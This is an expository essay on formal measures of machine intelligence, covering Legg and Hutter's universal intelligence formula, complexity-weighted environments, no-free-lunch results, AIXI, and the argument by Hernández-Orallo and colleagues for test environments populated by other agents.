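# Universal intelligence, realistic test environments and the measurement of cooperative ability

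## Agents, environments and the problem of weighting them

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of general ability, meant to apply to machines, animals and people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed the common features of experts' informal definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned this sentence into a formula that averages an agent's expected success over every environment a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight.

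José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues replied that environments chosen this way almost never contain other agents. They proposed a distribution of environments in which other agents are common. Some researchers would instead measure systems against a human standard, using tasks that people can learn to handle. All these proposals begin by scoring an individual, which leaves open how to score an agent's ability to cooperate.

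### The loop of action, observation and reward

The formal proposals share a model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The history is the sequence of observations, rewards and actions so far. An agent (or policy) is any rule that takes the history and gives a probability for each possible next action. A computer program, a giant look-up table or a person pushing buttons could implement the rule. An environment is likewise a rule that takes the history, including the latest action, and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.

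Legg and Hutter's tests use rewards because a tester may not be able to explain the task to the agent. Experimenters face the same problem with dogs, and use food to reward the right behaviour. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle, so specifying an environment is enough to specify a test. However, it is hard to separate an agent's ability to work out the task from its ability to solve it using the score, a drawback that Legg and Hutter acknowledge for animal experiments.

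Their own illustration is the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show: 0, 1 or 2. A correct guess wins both coins and a wrong one wins nothing. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is either $1 or $0. With fair coins the chances are 1/4 for no heads, 1/2 for one head and 1/4 for two, so the best strategy is to guess 1 every time, which earns 50 cents a round on average. If the coins lean heavily one way the best guess changes, and a good player will notice after a number of rounds and switch. The chance that each guess is right looks like this:

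| Guess | Fair coins | Coins that land heads 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 heads | 25% | 4% |
| 1 head | 50% | 32% |
| 2 heads | 25% | 64% |

A measure of intelligence must also specify how much early reward counts against late reward. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round from then on. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. Legg and Hutter build this weighting into the environments by admitting only those whose total reward can never exceed 1. An agent's success in an environment is then its expected total reward.

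### Why a test needs weights

Success in one environment shows skill at only one task, so a test of general ability needs many environments. It also needs a weight for each, because the weights can determine which agent scores highest. For example, a test might consist of the two versions of the coin game in the table. An agent that always guesses 1 averages 50 cents on the fair coins and 32 on the biased ones, while an agent that always guesses 2 averages 25 and 64. With equal weights, the agent that guesses 2 wins by 44.5 cents to 41, but with 60% of the weight on the fair coins, it loses by 40.6 to 42.8.

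An agent that counts the heads and adjusts its guess would come close to the best score in both versions over a long run, so it would beat both of the stubborn agents as long as each version gets some weight. A measure of general ability ought to favour such an agent, but its advantage depends on what else is in the test. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks of each, "Yes or No?" A "Yes" earns the note for each of the first twelve, but a "Yes" to the thirteenth gets the player shot. A player who has learned the pattern therefore dies, while one too dim to notice it may survive. If a test gave enough weight to environments like this one, it would rank the dim player higher.

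The environments in Legg and Hutter's set cannot all have equal weight, although equal weights may seem neutral. The set contains every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, including a fair coin, whose probabilities are computable even though its tosses are not. Each environment has a program, which is a finite string of symbols, so the environments can be listed, but the list is infinite. If each had the same weight above zero, the total would be infinite, and if each had zero weight, the total would be zero. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) states that some environments must weigh more than others.

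Equal weights do exist on a finite set, but results called no-free-lunch theorems show the problem with using them. The best-known paper, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997), concerns search algorithms, which look for the best value of an unknown function. It shows that an algorithm's better performance on one class of problems is offset by worse performance on another. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves a simple version for algorithms that learn to label things from examples. If every possible labelling is equally likely, the labels already seen carry no information about the rest, and every algorithm does exactly as well as random guessing. In the paper's example, the sky may be blue or green on each of four days, which gives sixteen equally weighted histories. After three blue days, two histories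 remain, one ending in blue and one in green, and they are equally likely. The odds would be the same after a thousand years of blue skies.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, extended the result to agents. His environments are finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states, each of which determines the next state, the observation and the reward for every action. He weighted all machines with the same number of states equally and kept only those that never return to a state they have left. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. The proof pairs machines that are identical except that one gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state and the other gives 0. Since that state occurs at most once, an agent reaches it with the same history in both machines and cannot treat them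 differently. If it takes that action, its reward averages 1/2 over the pair.

This proof depends on the ban on returning to earlier states. Without it, some learning would help even under equal weights. For example, in a machine with a single state, where each action always earns the same reward, an agent can try the actions and stay with the best. Hibbard still considers the ban realistic because, by the second law of thermodynamics, the universe never returns exactly to an earlier state. People cope by recognising situations similar to earlier ones, but under his equal weighting similarity is useless as a guide.

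Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over a finite set of functions if and only if the functions are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if reshuffling any function's values among its inputs always yields another function in the set. They add that the classes of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to have this property. The theorems therefore do not prove that general ability is impossible. They do show that a measure must favour some environments over others to tell agents apart, and that the past must be some guide to the future in the environments it favours.

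### Program length as a measure of simplicity

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments, and they define "simple" using ideas from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. A Turing machine is universal if, given a description of any other Turing machine followed by that machine's input, it produces the same output as that machine. The reference machine is the universal machine on which a theorist chooses to run all programs, so it is in effect a programming language.

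The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine U print x:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

A string of a trillion 0s has very low complexity, since a short program can print 0 a trillion times. For an irregular string such as 1110101100000101…, continued by tossing a coin, generally no program is better than one that contains the whole string. Most strings are irregular, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but far fewer short programs. At most one string in 512 has a program that is shorter than the string by ten bits or more.

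K depends on the reference machine, although switching machines changes it by at most a fixed number of bits. No algorithm can compute K in general. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that finding a short program for a string shows that its complexity is low, but failing to find one does not prove that it is high.

An environment's complexity is likewise the length of the shortest program that specifies its probabilities. The Two Coins Game needs a short program, and chess needs a longer one. Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe a highly complex environment, with intricate observations, that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

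Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so an environment of complexity K gets the weight 2⁻ᴷ. This weighting is called the universal prior. Ten extra bits reduce the weight to about a thousandth. For the weights to have a finite total, the programs must be prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The four strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 satisfy this, and their weights, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, add up to 1. If every string of bits counted as a program, the two strings of length 1 would have a total weight of 1, as would the four of length 2, the eight of length 3 and so on, so the sum would be infinite. The weight 2⁻ᴷ is also the chance that a series of coin tosses spells out a given program of K bits. Since no program begins another, the tosses can spell out at most one of them, so the chances add up to no more than 1.

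Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 counts as wrong on an intelligence test. An agent in an unknown environment likewise has many hypotheses that fit its history so far. Legg and Hutter want a measure under which agents that use the razor correctly do better on average, and that requires giving simple environments more weight.

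Hibbard objects that the razor is a rule for choosing answers, while the environments in an intelligence test are the questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so perhaps they should count for more. He concedes that if infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, the weights must shrink towards zero as complexity grows. This makes some preference for simplicity unavoidable in the long run, but it does not require the weight to halve with each extra bit or to start shrinking at once.

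Some critics have held that the no-free-lunch theorems rule out universal intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* replies briefly that the theorems assume uniform weights, which its measure does not use. This is correct but incomplete. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) agrees that his theorems never recommended a uniform distribution, but points out that a non-uniform one does not by itself favour any particular algorithm. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it suits the distribution, and in his view attempts to refute the theorems with program lengths simply assume a convenient distribution. Lattimore and Hutter do prove that some algorithm beats random guessing under a close relative of the universal prior, though they call their result "unfortunately extremely weak".

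Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in a range of tabular and image datasets, and got most of them well below the size that random labels would need. This suggests that real data are far more regular than data drawn uniformly at random, which is a good reason to reject equal weights. The evidence for 2⁻ᴷ in particular is weaker, because many other weightings also favour regularity, and because a set of labels, unlike an environment, doesn't respond to what an agent does.

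### When the environment contains other agents

An environment can contain other agents. For the agent under test, the environment consists of the game's rules and the other players, so replacing one of those players creates a new environment even if the rules stay the same. In game theory, reward corresponds to a payoff, which is what a player receives at the end of a game, given everyone's choices. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, the payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is another's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

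The standard example of mixed motives is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences. In the one-shot form there is a single round. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. With payoffs on the scale from 0 to 1, the game might look like this (your payoff first, then the other player's):

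| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| You defect | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Defecting earns you 1 instead of 0.6 if the other player cooperates, and 0.2 instead of 0 if the other player defects, so it is better either way. The same reasoning holds for the other player, so two players who follow it get 0.2 each when they could have had 0.6 each by cooperating. A test that counts only the agent's own reward will therefore score a defector above a cooperator against any given co-player.

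The effect of such cases on an agent's score depends on their weight. Under the universal prior, every bit of program needed to specify a capable co-player lowers the weight of the environment that contains it. Whether this is a defect depends on what the weights are supposed to represent, and people who accept the general idea of the measure can still disagree about which environments should count and how much. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weighting.

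## Legg and Hutter's average over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter present their formula as the last step in an argument that starts from experts' informal definitions of intelligence. They argue that if the starting definition is reasonable and each step holds, the formula is a reasonable definition too. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) sketched the idea in two pages, and *Universal Intelligence* gives the full argument. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would also fit systems whose senses, surroundings and motives are nothing like a person's. In Fievet's (2005) article *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, Legg describes intelligence as a global concept "of which human intelligence is a specific case".

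### One definition from seventy

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 71 definitions, of which 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from individual psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter themselves. W. V. Bingham, for example, defined intelligence as "the ability of an organism to solve new problems". W. F. Dearborn defined it as the capacity to learn or profit by experience. David Wechsler, who designed widely used IQ tests, defined it as the capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment.

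Legg and Hutter found three recurring features in definitions of intelligence. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it is related to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition doesn't mention learning or understanding because, in their view, it already implies such capacities, which an agent needs to succeed widely.

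Other definitions are harder to reconcile with Legg and Hutter's. A statement by 52 experts lists reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning. Legg and Hutter treat these abilities as causes of intelligence, which leaves room for abilities that people lack. Herbert Woodrow defined intelligence as the "capacity to acquire capacity", which raises the question of whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. Legg and Hutter answer that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and solving it eventually may require only trying every possibility, so intelligence is the ability to learn as fast as the problem allows.

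Several AI researchers include limits on time or computing power in their definitions of intelligence, but Legg and Hutter disagree. They argue that mentioning these limits is superfluous if every real system faces them, and that if some new kind of computer escaped them, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent. They add that no one would rate a rat with human-level abilities above a human just because its brain is smaller.

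The survey suggests that Legg and Hutter's summary is mainstream, but it can't show that these three features are the right ones to keep. They accept that no definition is objectively correct, and claim only that some are more concise, precise and general. A few of the definitions they collected have a social element that the summary omits. Howard Gardner's, for example, requires that the problems solved or the products made be valued in a cultural setting. Legg and Hutter respond to a similar definition by saying that culture is part of the agent's environment. This response works only if the environments in their measure contain a culture, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues deny that they do.

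### Goals, time and the set of environments

Legg and Hutter first give the agent a goal. An agent without one might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence. They define the goal through a reward signal, so a tester can set any task that the agent can discover from its rewards. If a designer instead built one goal into each agent, a tester could examine each agent on only that goal.

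In Legg and Hutter's model, the agent's reward comes from the environment. One objection is that the universe doesn't give rewards. Pain from touching something hot arises in the person who touches it, so perhaps reward belongs inside the agent. Legg and Hutter reply that an agent in control of its own reward could constantly give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They concede that a more accurate model would have a third part, a goal system that reads the state of the environment and issues the reward, but they treat it as part of the environment to keep the model simple.

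The next step is to weigh early reward against late reward. Reinforcement learning usually does this by discounting, which multiplies the reward in round i by γⁱ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of an agent π in an environment μ is then

V(π, μ, γ) = (1/Γ) · E( γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … )

Here rᵢ is the reward in round i, E is the expected value, and Γ is the sum of all the discount factors, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and as 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away. An agent with this discount rate effectively plans about 1/(1 − γ) = 20 rounds ahead.

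Legg and Hutter see two problems with discounting by a fixed γ. Whatever γ the tester picks, some task requires looking further ahead. For example, a horizon of five moves is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Each γ also gives a different measure, and they want a single measure. They considered discounting round i by 1/i² instead, which makes the horizon grow with the agent's age. They find this appealing because people rarely plan further ahead than the number of years they have already lived.

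They settled on something simpler, the cap of 1 on total reward. Discounting does two jobs, keeping the total finite and fixing the trade-off between early and late reward. The cap does both, so the agent's value needs no discount:

V(π, μ) = E( r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … ) ≤ 1

One environment might give a reward of up to 1/2 in the first round, up to 1/4 in the second and so on, while another might give none until round one million. There is still a trade-off between early and late reward, but it now depends on how much weight the measure gives to environments with each reward schedule.

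To cover "a wide range of environments", the set should be as large as possible. The largest candidate is the set of all rules that assign probabilities to observations and rewards. There are uncountably many such rules, and some have no finite description, so no computer could run a test with them. Most would also be infinitely complex, with little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter therefore keep only the computable rules, whose complexity still has no upper limit.

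Critics have called computability too strong an assumption, since the physical universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter answer that no known law of physics is incomputable in the relevant sense. Chaotic and quantum systems can be very hard to simulate, but a Turing machine with enough time could simulate them. Even if physicists discovered an incomputable process, computable approximations would still be accurate in a very wide range of situations. An agent that did well across computable environments would therefore most likely cope with the real one.

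The last step is the weighting, which rests on Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already score people on their use of the razor. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 was one example. Another is Raven's progressive matrices, in which people continue a sequence of shapes and the correct answer is the one that follows from the simplest pattern.

Occam's razor can fail in a single environment, as it did in the game with the $10 notes, so it only has to succeed on average under the weights. If simple environments carry more weight, an agent that bets on the simplest explanation of its history will be right in environments that make up more of the total weight. Testers can also adjust the weights to make the measure reflect knowledge of the world. Legg and Hutter suggest measuring complexity relative to background knowledge such as Wikipedia, so that environments which Wikipedia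 helps to describe would count as simpler.

### The formula at work

The universal intelligence of an agent is the weighted sum of its values:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.
- π is the agent.
- E is the set of all computable environments that respect the cap on total reward, and μ is one member of it.
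- K(μ) is the complexity of μ in bits, and 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.

The weights add up to no more than 1 and no value exceeds 1, so Υ always lies between 0 and 1. This makes it an absolute score, unlike an IQ, which ranks a person against a population. Legg and Hutter consider an absolute scale essential for machines, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines keeps changing as technology advances.

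Suppose three environments have complexities of 3, 5 and 20 bits, and two agents score 0 in every other environment. One agent, a generalist, scores 0.6 in each of the two simpler environments and 0 in the complex one, while the other, a specialist, scores the maximum of 1 in the complex environment and 0 in the simpler two.

| Complexity | Weight | Generalist's value | Adds to its Υ | Specialist's value | Adds to its Υ |
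|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.6 | 0.01875 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.00000095 |
| Total | | | about 0.094 | | about 0.000001 |

The generalist's score is about 98,000 times as high, although it is mediocre at everything it does. To catch up, the specialist would have to master about 98,000 different 20-bit environments, which would make it no longer a specialist. Legg and Hutter intend this result, because they want to measure breadth. However, the gap depends as much on the simplicity of the generalist's two environments as on their number. An agent that earned 0.00001 in the 3-bit environment and nothing anywhere else would also outrank the specialist.

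Legg and Hutter (2006) point out in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that the sum equals the agent's value in a single environment, ξ (xi). This environment can be thought of as a lottery that draws an environment at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and puts the agent into it without revealing which one it is. If the weights add up to less than 1, there is some chance that no environment is drawn and the agent gets no reward. Υ(π) is the expected reward of agent π in this lottery.

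### From random actions to AIXI

*Universal Intelligence* ranks imaginary agents to check that the formula agrees with common sense. An agent that acts at random has the lowest score, apart from agents that try to fail. It still gets some reward, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does, but it makes no use of regularities in its environment.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low. Its value in chess is very high, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue does nothing else. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Legg and Hutter do not rank Deep Blue against the random agent, and outside chess the comparison would depend on what Deep Blue happened to output.

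A very simple learner scores higher than both the random agent and Deep Blue. It keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. Nine times in ten it picks the action with the highest average, and otherwise a random one. Almost every environment has some regularity that such a table can capture, so the learner beats the random agent nearly everywhere. It beats Deep Blue because Deep Blue misses even trivial regularities.

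The table learner fails in an environment that rewards the agent only for doing the opposite of what it did last time, because it ignores its previous action. A learner whose table covers the last two rounds can find this pattern. Both learners fail in an environment with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward every round. Climbing gives no reward, but the ride down in the next round gives sixteen times as much as resting in that round would. An agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total, and one that climbs whenever it can collects 1/3. An agent has to add up its next two rewards to prefer climbing, so Legg and Hutter rank a learner that does this higher still.

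They conclude that the more flexible agent scores higher each time, but the argument is informal. A longer table has more entries to fill and therefore learns more slowly, which matters when the total reward has a cap. In the environment that rewards alternation, the largest possible reward halves every round, so a learner that needs ten rounds to spot the pattern has less than a thousandth of the total left to earn. Other environments give out their reward more slowly, so the larger table may well score higher overall, but that depends on the whole weighted sum. Legg and Hutter say that for more complex agents it is usually difficult to prove which one scores higher.

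Legg and Hutter decline to place humans on the scale. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain specialises in processing signals from the sense organs. Legg and Hutter suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind a person. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, mention an experiment in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm in small random environments. They suspect that such random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

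AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score. In each round, AIXI multiplies the weight of every computable environment by the probability that the environment would have produced the history so far. It then works through all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two environments, each lasting two rounds, and that the agent can press button A or button B. In the first environment (complexity 3 bits), A gives a reward of 0.5 each time and B gives none. In the second (5 bits), B gives 0.5 and A gives none. AIXI presses A first, because the first environment has four times the weight. If it receives a reward, it presses A again and ends with a total of 1. If not, only the second environment fits the history, so it switches to B and ends with 0.5. Its score is 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 0.5,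 or about 0.141. Pressing B first and then adapting would give about 0.094.

An agent that always pressed B would beat AIXI in the second environment, by 1 to 0.5, but its overall score would be only 1/32, or about 0.031. AIXI's lead is in the average over all the environments. As Hutter explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an agent that fits a particular environment more closely can outperform AIXI there, though it will probably do worse elsewhere.

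AIXI has this lead because Υ is the expected reward from the lottery, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises it. This requires AIXI and the measure to share a reference machine, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes. Hutter first defined an ordering of agents to match AIXI's equations, and he and Legg later derived Υ from that ordering. AIXI's first place is therefore not evidence that Υ measures intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes AIXI's "twin sister", which minimises expected reward and so has the lowest possible score.

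Legg and Hutter have a better argument, based on theorems about what AIXI can do. They cite a proof that AIXI converges to the best possible performance in every environment where a general agent can do so. These environments include prediction, classification and bandit problems, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines. They argue that because AIXI, the agent with the highest Υ, is this capable, a very high Υ must indicate great power.

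Legg and Hutter also cite a theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that every agent, even one that acts at random, is Pareto optimal in a class of environments this broad, so the theorem does not distinguish AIXI from other agents. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that a stricter version, balanced Pareto optimality, is equivalent to having the maximum Υ, so it adds nothing to that measure.

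### Replies to the objections

The most common complaint Legg and Hutter heard was that their definition was obviously wrong. One of them chased a critic out of a conference centre and down the street to ask why, but didn't get an explanation. Other critics had more specific objections.

One objection is that nobody can compute Υ, because nobody can compute K. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. In mathematics, an infinite sequence is random, roughly, if it has no significant regularity. No one can check for every possible regularity, so in practice statisticians run a finite number of tests. But if passing those tests were the definition of randomness, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would likewise keep the strongest definition of intelligence and look for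 better approximations to it.

They proposed replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time, which makes the new measure computable. This also fits intuition, since few people would call a short program simple if it took an enormous time to run. Hernández-Orallo had already based a test, the C-test, on such a measure. It asks people to continue sequences such as a, d, g, j. Legg and Hutter praised the test but objected that its environments are passive, because an answer never affects what comes next.

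Legg and Veness later built an interactive test. They generated random programs in a language with eight basic symbols and used each program as an environment. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so they could weight the environments without computing K. They discarded programs that ran too long. They replaced the cap on total reward with trials of fixed length, since there is no way to know whether a program's rewards will stay within the cap. They also ran a second version of each program with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

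In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the order Legg and Veness expected. From worst to best, they were a random agent, an agent that tracked only the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI did not come first in shorter trials, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. The same conflict between flexibility and speed makes Legg and Hutter's informal ranking uncertain.

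The experiment counters the objection that the measure could never be used. It is weaker evidence that the measure is correct, because the experimenters judged the results against their own expected ranking of the agents, and all the agents that learned were reinforcement learners. Legg and Veness accept that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct.

The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle object to any test based only on behaviour. Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Searle imagined a room in which he produces good answers in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Legg and Hutter agree that both arguments apply to their measure, but reply that they do not care how an agent achieves its results. An agent that solves a huge range of problems has the ability they want to measure,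 even if it is absurdly inefficient. They add that it is unclear how to define understanding if it makes no measurable difference to performance.

Block's lookup table could score highly under Legg and Hutter's formula. AIXI's expected rewards add up to at most 1, so the expected reward remaining after enough rounds is arbitrarily small. If there are finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards, there are also finitely many histories up to that round, and a finite table could list AIXI's action for each. The table would score almost as high as AIXI, although it would be unimaginably large and no general procedure could fill it in. Legg and Hutter accept that a high Υ is enough for intelligence, so anyone who denies that the table is intelligent must disagree with them.

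Such tables also help answer a question Legg and Hutter left open, whether some theorem might limit how high computable agents can score. A finite table is computable, so no theorem can show that all computable agents score well below AIXI. There could still be a limit for machines of a feasible size.

The remaining objection is that the formula leaves out consciousness, creativity, emotion and free will. Legg and Hutter answer that these matter to their project only if they affect performance in some well-defined environment. If they do, as Legg and Hutter expect of creativity, Υ already accounts for them because it covers every such environment. If they don't, they may still exist, but they are irrelevant to building powerful and flexible machines. This is a fair reply given that aim, though it won't satisfy someone who thinks consciousness is part of what "intelligence" means. It also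 shows only that a useful capacity contributes something to Υ. The size of the contribution depends on the weight of the environments where the capacity helps, so the contribution of an ability to deal with other agents depends on the weight of environments that contain them.

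## Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' case for environments full of other agents

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, argue that environments containing other agents have almost no weight in a measure like Legg and Hutter's. They accept most of the framework, including the definition of intelligence as good performance over many environments and the need for a formal rule to set the weights. But they would replace the universal prior with a distribution in which every environment has inhabitants that have survived a process of selection.

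### Why random environments are nearly empty

Drawing an environment from the universal prior amounts to writing its program by coin tosses. Some of the possible programs simulate worlds that contain intelligent life, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues put the probability of drawing such a world at "almost 0" for many reference machines. Restricting the draw to three-dimensional worlds with realistic physics wouldn't help, since Mars has realistic physics too. The researchers say that using the universal prior to evaluate intelligence might be like evaluating agents for Mars.

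They give no calculation, but simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose the rules of a game take 20 bits and a competent opponent takes another 200. Adding the opponent divides the environment's weight by 2²⁰⁰, a number with 61 digits. In principle, a short program might avoid these extra bits by running simple laws of physics until life evolved, because it wouldn't have to describe the other agents separately. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mention earlier work on such universes but don't estimate their weight. The program would still have to specify where in its universe the tested agent sits and what earns it reward, which could take many bits, so "almost 0" is plausible but unproven.

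Guaranteeing the presence of other agents does not solve the problem if they come from the same kind of prior. Hernández-Orallo had earlier designed a class of environments that always contain two other agents, whose behaviour comes from a universal distribution. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) write in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* that these agents were so unsophisticated that it was very difficult to find any social behaviour in the environments. People and fairly simple learning programs got similar scores on a test based on this class. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues consider several explanations, including the lack of social tasks. The other agents therefore have to be competent, because doing well among bacteria or sea sponges would have little to do with what people call social intelligence.

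The universal prior also puts much of its weight on very simple tasks. A very simple program can beat the smartest human at many of these, so an average dominated by them could rank the program above the human. Hibbard had suggested leaving out environments below a minimum complexity, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider any particular minimum arbitrary. They prefer to look for the highest level of complexity at which an agent does significantly better than chance. But raising the complexity does not make environments more social, and the researchers add that even very complex random environments would be very different from anything a human, an animal or a robot meets in its life.

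### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues draw on comparative psychology, which compares the abilities of different species, to argue that other agents matter to intelligence. Their main evidence comes from *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), in which Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to young children and two species of ape. María Victoria Hernández-Lloreda co-wrote both papers.

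The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it changed places, judging which of two quantities was larger, and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included solving a problem after watching someone else do it, following a person's gaze, and working out what someone had tried and failed to do. The results were as follows:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
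| Number tested | 105 | 106 | 32 |
| Age | 2.5 years | 3 to 21 years | 3 to 10 years |
| Correct on physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Correct on social tasks | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

Herrmann and colleagues tested two explanations of human ability. If people have more general intelligence than apes, children should lead in both physical and social tasks. If people have a special set of skills for learning from and communicating with others, there should be an age, before schooling, at which children lead only in the social tasks. The results fit the second explanation. Adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical problems too, but Herrmann and colleagues attribute this largely to what children absorb from the people around them. They expect a child who grew up outside any human culture to develop few distinctively human skills.

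Tomasello and Herrmann (2010), in *Ape and human cognition*, add that people have also evolved the motivation to live and work together. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues quote them to argue that human social skills serve complex forms of cooperation as well as competition.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, reject comparisons of this kind. They list the 2007 experiment among nine studies in which the apes and the children differed in much more than species. Only the apes were in cages, and most of them had not spent their lives, as the children had, among people who point at things and hand them over. The groups also differed in age, recruitment and testing procedure. In an older experiment on pointing, only two of the apes had grown up in human cultural environments, and Leavens found that those two did about as well as the children. Leavens and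 colleagues conclude that such studies cannot separate the effects of evolution from those of upbringing.

This criticism weakens the claim that the children's lead is innate more than it weakens the case for social environments. If the apes did worse for lack of human company, that also suggests how much an agent's abilities can depend on other agents. A bigger gap in the argument is that comparing three primate species cannot show how much social environments should count in a measure meant for every possible agent. Someone could accept all of Herrmann and colleagues' findings and still regard social skill as a human speciality, as navigation is a speciality of homing pigeons.

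### Why not copy the human world?

Random environments may lack other agents, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reject the simple fix of building environments that include them, such as the simulated nursery school that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed. They want a formal, mathematical definition that doesn't take people as its standard, and choosing the surroundings of adults or small children is arbitrary. They also think such a test would be useless for measuring intelligence far beyond the human level.

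Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that intelligence results from millions of generations of evolution among other living things, so a definition of intelligence should place agents among others of similar intelligence. They draw on artificial life, a field in which researchers put a population of simulated creatures into a virtual world and let them evolve.

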